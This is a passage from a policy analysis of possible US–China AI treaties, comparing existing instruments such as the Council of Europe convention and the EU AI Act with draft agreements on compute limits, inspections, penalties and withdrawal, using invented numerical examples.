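The narrower version of the promise would require almost no change, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to start a war on its own. A 2023 Pentagon directive already required that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The broader version could require real changes. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

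The leaders could have put an AI commitment in writing that week, but none of the four points in the joint declaration they issued with Putin on 19 November concerns AI. The declaration criticised the International Criminal Court and covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies and nuclear risks, according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026). Its emphasis on state consent suggests that the three would object to an AI tribunal that could open cases without their permission.

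### Objections to penalties and objections to limits

A government may reject a strict AI treaty because it dislikes the penalties (P in the joining condition) or the limit itself (C). Softer enforcement can persuade a government to join only if the penalties are keeping it out.

American officials mostly object to limits on AI and to any international body that might set them. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

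The administration also fears losing its lead. Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent doubted in May that there would be any talks if China were leading, and that he wanted to spread American practices and values to the rest of the world. In November he argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay at the frontier.

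China speaks more favourably of global governance. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that by July 2026 China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones. But the 2023 initiative contained no penalties. In it, China also insisted on national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back.

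Beijing sees American controls on advanced chips as an example of such obstruction. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. China's latest five-year plan also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", which would be hard to reconcile with an agreed slowdown.

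| Government | Objection | If an AI treaty had no penalties |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An international body would control AI | Weaker, but it remains if a body sets or supervises the limits |
| United States | A limit would cost the country its lead | It remains |
| United States | Regulation could destroy economic value | It remains for any costly limit |
| China | Chip controls hold back its development | It remains if the controls continue |
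| China | A few countries would write the rules for everyone | It remains unless China helps to write them |

Removing the penalties would not fully answer any of these objections. Suppose a government expects a gain of 4 from the other side's restraint (G), a loss of 6 from its own limit and a loss of 1 from expected penalties, and that it gets 0 by staying out. Joining is worth −3. Without penalties it is worth −2, so the government still stays out. Joining without penalties may be worth even less than −2, because G would fall if the other side became more likely to cheat.

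An escape clause has a similar problem. A government that thinks it must stay ahead every year would want to use the clause every year, as the herring states did when the consequences of using it were too small.

The form of the limit might matter more. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead. If both countries agreed never to build anything more capable than today's best American model, China would catch up after a year. If both instead stopped work for six months, the United States would still be twelve months ahead afterwards. A pause would therefore address the American worry better, provided the United States could check that Chinese work had stopped. China might reject a pause because it would preserve China's disadvantage. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), already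 suspects the United States of wanting to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

Public statements are an imperfect guide to what a government would accept. In Fearon's model, each side has a reason to hold out for better terms, so a leader who says he will never slow down may be bargaining. Trump's position also softened. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails, but in November he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He is now open to some limits, but far from accepting a costly one.

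American policy may change further. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Not everyone in American politics shares the administration's objections. One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her view is not her party's policy, and a domestic ban would not by itself commit the United States to a treaty.

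### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects all three. States outside Europe can join, and several helped negotiate it, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

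The convention gives reluctant governments wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these activities must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence entirely, including military AI, so other parties have much less to dispute than they do under the security exception in trade law.

Negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The United States and some other non-European states wanted the treaty to apply mainly to public bodies, while the European Union wanted it to cover companies too. The compromise applies the convention directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The second option is close to an opt-out, though a party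 that chooses it must still take some action.

The convention also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A private company training a powerful new model could therefore fall largely outside the convention.

Enforcement is light. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an oversight body at home. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty has no international court or fixed penalty, and a party can leave after about three months' notice.

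The first ten signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, signed on the opening day in September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, when nobody had yet ratified. A signature does not make a state a party, and the Biden administration's signature does not commit its successor to seek ratification. Given the current administration's hostility to global governance, American ratification looks unlikely for now. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

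The convention fits the claim that flexibility attracts members. The negotiators made the concession on companies partly to keep the United States involved, and the United States signed. But nobody can tell whether the United States would have refused a stricter text. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, so it can go ahead without the United States or any other great power. This rule prevents any great power from having the leverage Russia had over Kyoto, but it also gives a great power that has stayed out little reason to join.

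### Fines in Europe and a pledge in Washington

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has much stronger penalties. The most serious violations, such as using AI for a banned practice, can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent, so a developer with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Act allows the European Commission to fine these developers from August 2026.

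Even these fines are not fully automatic, because the Commission decides whether to impose one and how large to make it, and the company can challenge it in court. But the company's home government has no veto, so an American developer that wants European customers must follow the Act whether or not the US government approves.

The EU's AI Act is poor evidence of what a state would accept from other states, because its fines fall mainly on companies, which must obey the law wherever they do business. The EU's members did agree to common rules, but they already shared a parliament, a court and a large market, and the United States and China share none of these. The members also excluded AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses most relevant to an arms treaty. European governments made the same exception for themselves in the Council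 of Europe convention.

In the United States, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

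Outside auditors might learn things about AI development that a future inspectorate would also want to know. But the companies made their promises to their own government, which can relax or ignore those commitments. China gained no right to see an audit or to complain if a company breaks a promise, and the United States accepted no limit on its own conduct.

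## How much automatic enforcement an AI treaty could carry

Researchers outside government have drafted agreements that would give the United States and China rights over each other's AI work, including inspections and penalties. No government has adopted these drafts. They differ more in who could enforce them and how a state could get out than in the limits they set.

### The main proposals

*International governance of civilian AI* (Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, 2023) proposed certifying whole jurisdictions and restricting trade with those that lacked a certificate. This system would probably work like the ozone treaty's trade measures, since a country that lost its certificate would be in the same position as one that never had it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the nuclear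 and chemical weapons treaties.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as a deal between the two countries that others would join later.

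*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a similar limit on training and focuses on how the treaty should end. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to examine whether such a pause could hold.

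| Point | MIRI draft, 2025 | Finke's design, 2026 | Pause in Gan's model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above the limit, hidden chips, or evidence of work on superintelligence | Training above the limit | Discovery of a secret advance |
| Penalty | Extra monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, and force as a last resort | Mainly damage to reputation | The other country restarts development |
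| Who decides | The United States and China by consensus, though any party may use force alone | Each government | Each government |
| Escape or exit | Exemptions for approved uses; exit on 12 months' notice, after giving up AI hardware | Five-year term, possible two-year extension, exit on four months' notice | Either country can reconsider at review dates |
| Nonparties | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and the same exposure to force | Pressure to join | Not modelled |

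### Strict limits, but a veto over penalties

The MIRI draft has the harshest penalties of the three, but the two leading powers could block most of them. The treaty's Executive Council initially consists of just the United States and China, and "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members". If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or "relinquishment of AI hardware", call for sanctions, or recommend force. The article on disputes does not require an accused member to abstain, so either power could block a finding against itself, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can.

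The same applies to surprise inspections of suspected secret sites. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes it down, whereas under their text it "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council". Once the Council approves, the inspected country must open the site within 24 hours, much faster than under the convention. But these inspections would be of little use against the two countries that matter most, because each could refuse approval. They would have to rely on permanent monitoring of declared facilities, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services.

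Two clauses come closer to automatic enforcement. If the treaty's technical body cannot be sure that chips are free of prohibited work, the "AI hardware must be powered off", even if nobody has proved a violation. Unauthorised development beyond the limits also "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", which removes any argument about intent. However, each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, including a decision to shut down that member's own data centre.

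If the Council is deadlocked, the draft still permits force. Where there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence or is about to, a party may sabotage the project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, destroy the hardware. The state that acts judges the evidence itself, as the United States claims the right to do under the security exception in trade law, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit right to act makes deterrence clearer and lets the treaty set conditions on the use of force. This may be true against a small state, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe, and carrying it out on mistaken evidence could start a war. If one of the two leading powers accuses the other, it may therefore not dare to use force, even when the accused has vetoed the draft's other penalties.

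### A numerical example

Drafters could remove the veto and make penalties automatic, but a state might then refuse to join. An example with invented numbers shows how the terms of the joining condition affect this choice.

In each period, membership brings a state a gain of 10 from the others' restraint and costs it 6 to comply. It has a 10 percent chance of an adverse finding, which may be mistaken, and a penalty would cost it 60. Let *a* be the share of findings that lead to the penalty. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 60 × *a*, or 6*a*, so membership is worth

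10 − 6 − 6*a* = 4 − 6*a*

If staying out is worth 0, the state joins only when the penalty follows at most two thirds of findings. If the penalty followed every finding, membership would be worth −2.

| Situation | Value of membership | Value of staying out | Highest acceptable share of findings penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 4 − 6*a* | 0 | Two thirds |
| Exclusion makes staying out costly | 4 − 6*a* | −2 | All |
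| An escape price caps the loss at 30, but partners' escapes cut the gain to 9 | 3 − 3*a* | 0 | All |
| Better verification halves the chance of a finding to 5 percent | 4 − 3*a* | 0 | All, with 1 to spare |
| An outsider can free-ride | 4 − 6*a* | 5 | None, because it never joins |

Exclusion and the escape price each make fully automatic enforcement only just acceptable. If partners used the escape clause more often and cut the gain to 8, the highest acceptable share would fall back to two thirds, the same as without the clause. Better verification has no such drawback for a state that intends to comply, because fewer mistaken findings lower its expected penalty without weakening the penalty for cheats.

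Softer enforcement cannot help in the free-riding case, because even without penalties membership is worth 4, less than the 5 from staying outside. Drafters would have to increase the gain from joining, make compliance less burdensome, or make staying outside worse.

The example also assumes that the gain stays at 10 however weak enforcement is. The enforcement school would object that partners cheat more when penalties are unlikely. Suppose the gain is only 5 without penalties and rises steadily to 13 when a penalty follows every finding. Membership is then worth 2*a* − 1, and the state joins only if a penalty follows at least half of findings. A government that distrusts its rival may therefore want more automatic enforcement.

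Averages may also understate a government's reluctance. If the loss of 60 represents closing its largest data centres, the government may reject even a small chance of a mistaken penalty.

### When either of two powers can stop the treaty

The United States and China have little hope of free-riding on each other, because neither is likely to stop while the other continues. The realistic alternative to joining a treaty is therefore a race between them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

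This replaces the free-rider's 5 in the example with the government's own estimate of how the race would go. A government that expects to win safely might still put that at 5, and then no change to the penalties would persuade it to join. One that fears losing control of the technology might put it below −2 and accept fully automatic enforcement. Finke similarly expects governments that believe more strongly in large-scale risks from AI to care less about preserving their sovereignty. Finke's example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accepted international inspection partly because they feared nuclear war.

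Because each power can stop the treaty, each also has leverage over its terms, as Russia had over Kyoto. In Fearon's bargaining model, the side that loses less without a deal can hold out longer. In an AI treaty, that side is the government less worried about the race, so the more worried government would probably have to make the larger concessions.

An agreement between the two would not last if other countries kept developing AI. Scher and colleagues guess that the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years, so their draft denies nonparties AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2025, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML made the lithography machines needed to make those processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Belfield's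 similar idea for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Restricting trade in chips could therefore push states to join an AI treaty, as restricting trade in CFCs did for the ozone treaty, but it would mainly work on countries other than the United States and China. The United States is too central to the chip supply chain to fear exclusion. China already faces American chip controls, and the threat of losing chips it already cannot buy would give it no further reason to join. Offering China access would be a stronger inducement, but China would have to trust the United States to keep supplying the chips. *Treaty-Following AI* lists continued enforcement of benefit-sharing terms as a likely difficulty for agreements on advanced AI.

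The leverage would also shrink over time. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging chip industry, and every country that fears exclusion has a reason to build one. If several states could make advanced chips, all of those states would have to cooperate to withhold them.

### When a temporary suspension has lasting effects

A government that suspends a tariff cut can restore it later. But if a state suspends a limit on AI training and trains a model, then even after the suspension ends it can still use the model, copy it or build on what it learned.

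In the earlier model of a priced escape, the gain ends with the suspension. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that suspending the limit for a year has a price of 4 and brings an advantage worth 3 a year. The price deters routine use if the advantage lasts only one year. But if the advantage lasts indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.8, it is worth 3/(1 − 0.8), or 15, and a price of 4 is far too low. Raising the price above 15 might lead a government under pressure to cheat or leave instead. The other members would also keep losing after the suspension ended, so they would have less reason to accept the clause.

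The effect of a suspension also depends on when it happens. In the scenario that Gan uses, a "follower" representing China starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. During a pause both countries keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months. After two years the follower would need only 5.74 months, so a six-month suspension would leave it behind at the start of the pause but let it catch up two years later. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader from the beginning, it would need only 4.4 months.

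These figures are illustrative and were not measured in either country. They would change if the treaty slowed the growth in computing power, and the MIRI draft lets the Council limit annual chip production partly to slow that growth. But whatever the exact numbers, the same suspension allows more progress later in the treaty as long as both countries accumulate chips.

Some harm might be impossible to compensate for. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If they are right about the danger, no amount of compensation would be enough to make up for using an escape clause to build it. Governments that think catastrophe unlikely would still have to worry about the lasting lead that superintelligence could give the country that built it.

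The argument applies more to the central limit on training than to the other duties. For example, if a flood damages a monitored data centre, its owner may need three more months to move the chips to another one. Inspectors could seal the chips in the meantime, so the delay would do no lasting harm. An escape clause is safer for duties like this one, where others can reverse a suspension. The MIRI draft also lets the technical body approve exemptions in advance for uses such as medical technology, subject to each power's veto. This resembles the ozone treaty's essential-use exemptions.

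### Candidate packages

Negotiators could combine these elements in several ways. No published draft contains any of the packages below in full. Arguments without a named author are inferences from the earlier treaties and the invented example.

#### Automatic inspection with political penalties

This package comes closest to what great powers have accepted before. In a council of two, an inspection could go ahead unless both members objected, so the suspect would have no veto. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would prevent harassment. Gan's model suggests that this could be enough to discourage cheating without a court. A country that discovers its rival's secret advance in time restarts its own development, and a rival that expects this response gains less from cheating.

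The difficulty is discovering the advance in time. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, deterring an advance takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and verified safety research by both countries extends it to 25.5 months. All three limits are well short of Plan A's five years. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

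Inspectors may also see things that a government wants to hide for other reasons. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to verify it can threaten a state's security. Gan's model includes only the resources spent on monitoring, so it probably understates this obstacle.

#### Small automatic penalties with larger discretionary ones

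A treaty could require a data centre that inspectors cannot verify to shut down automatically until they are satisfied, and leave governments to decide on sanctions case by case. In the invented example, suppose every finding leads to a shutdown that causes a loss of 10, and governments add a further 50 in half of cases. The expected loss is 0.1 × (10 + 25), or 3.5. That leaves membership worth 0.5, so the state joins, although it would have rejected an automatic penalty of 60. A shutdown also stops the suspected work while governments argue about what happened.

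But the average penalty for each finding also falls, from 60 to 35, so a cheat has less to lose. The shutdown affects only hardware that inspectors know about, and a government planning to break the treaty would probably use a secret site. The shutdown also has to be hard to resist. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but warn that owners could probably bypass current methods of remote monitoring. A working switch would create a new danger, because a rival could use it in a crisis unrelated to AI.

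#### A priced and time-limited suspension

A government in difficulty might leave a treaty for good if it can't suspend its obligations. Rosendorff and Milner's model supports this argument for trade, and Finke argues more generally that a treaty is more likely to be violated if it preserves too little sovereignty. An escape clause may suit an AI treaty in one respect, because governments' views of AI's risks and benefits could change quickly.

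The lasting effects of a training run are a stronger argument on the other side, at least for the treaty's central limit. The state that ran it could offer to share the resulting model to reduce its lead, but sharing would also spread whatever made the model dangerous. This package therefore fits the treaty's supporting duties much better than its central limit.

#### Long notice before exit

Under the MIRI draft, a party that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The notice would give the other members time to respond, and a new government might reverse the decision to leave, as Hungary's did with the International Criminal Court.

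Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal, because a state outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to compete, and the members would need to react before it could use them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a doubtful precedent because, by Finke's own account, several parties violated it, and any of them could end it with two years' notice once its minimum term was over.

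Requiring a country that withdraws to surrender its hardware is harder to defend than requiring 12 months' notice. It would make leaving so damaging that a cautious government might never join, and the other members would have no easy way to collect the chips from a great power that refused. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and give North Korea as an example. The notice period also restrains only a government that announces its departure. In Gan's scenario, a secret project two years into the pause could catch up in less than half the notice period.

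#### Entry into force only when named states join

It would suit the United States and China well if the treaty took effect only once both had ratified it, because each has little reason to accept a limit that does not bind the other.

If the treaty needs the consent of both leading states, either can delay it for as long as it likes. Requiring more states to consent would protect the agreement better against outsiders but would give each of them the same power. Finke assumes that all NATO members and China sign, so more than thirty states could veto the treaty if it required consent from them all. Starting with the two leaders and using chip supply to bring in the rest requires fewer consents, as long as the supply chain stays narrow.

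#### How far a combined package could go

These packages can be combined. Suppose the treaty starts only when both powers join, inspections are automatic, and better verification reduces the chance of an adverse finding to 5 percent. Every finding leads to a shutdown, which is a loss of 10, and in half of cases governments add a penalty of 50. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 35, or 1.75, so membership is worth 2.25 in the invented example. A government that expects nothing from a race would join, as would one that expects a benefit of 2. A government that values the race at 5 would stay out even if nobody punished violations.

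Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty is lacking and propose building up to it in stages. Governments would start with joint declarations and communication channels, then test verification, and only then agree to binding limits. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 corresponds to an early stage. Testing inspection methods first would be useful whatever treaty followed, because both governments could learn how often inspectors make mistakes before agreeing that a finding should trigger a penalty.
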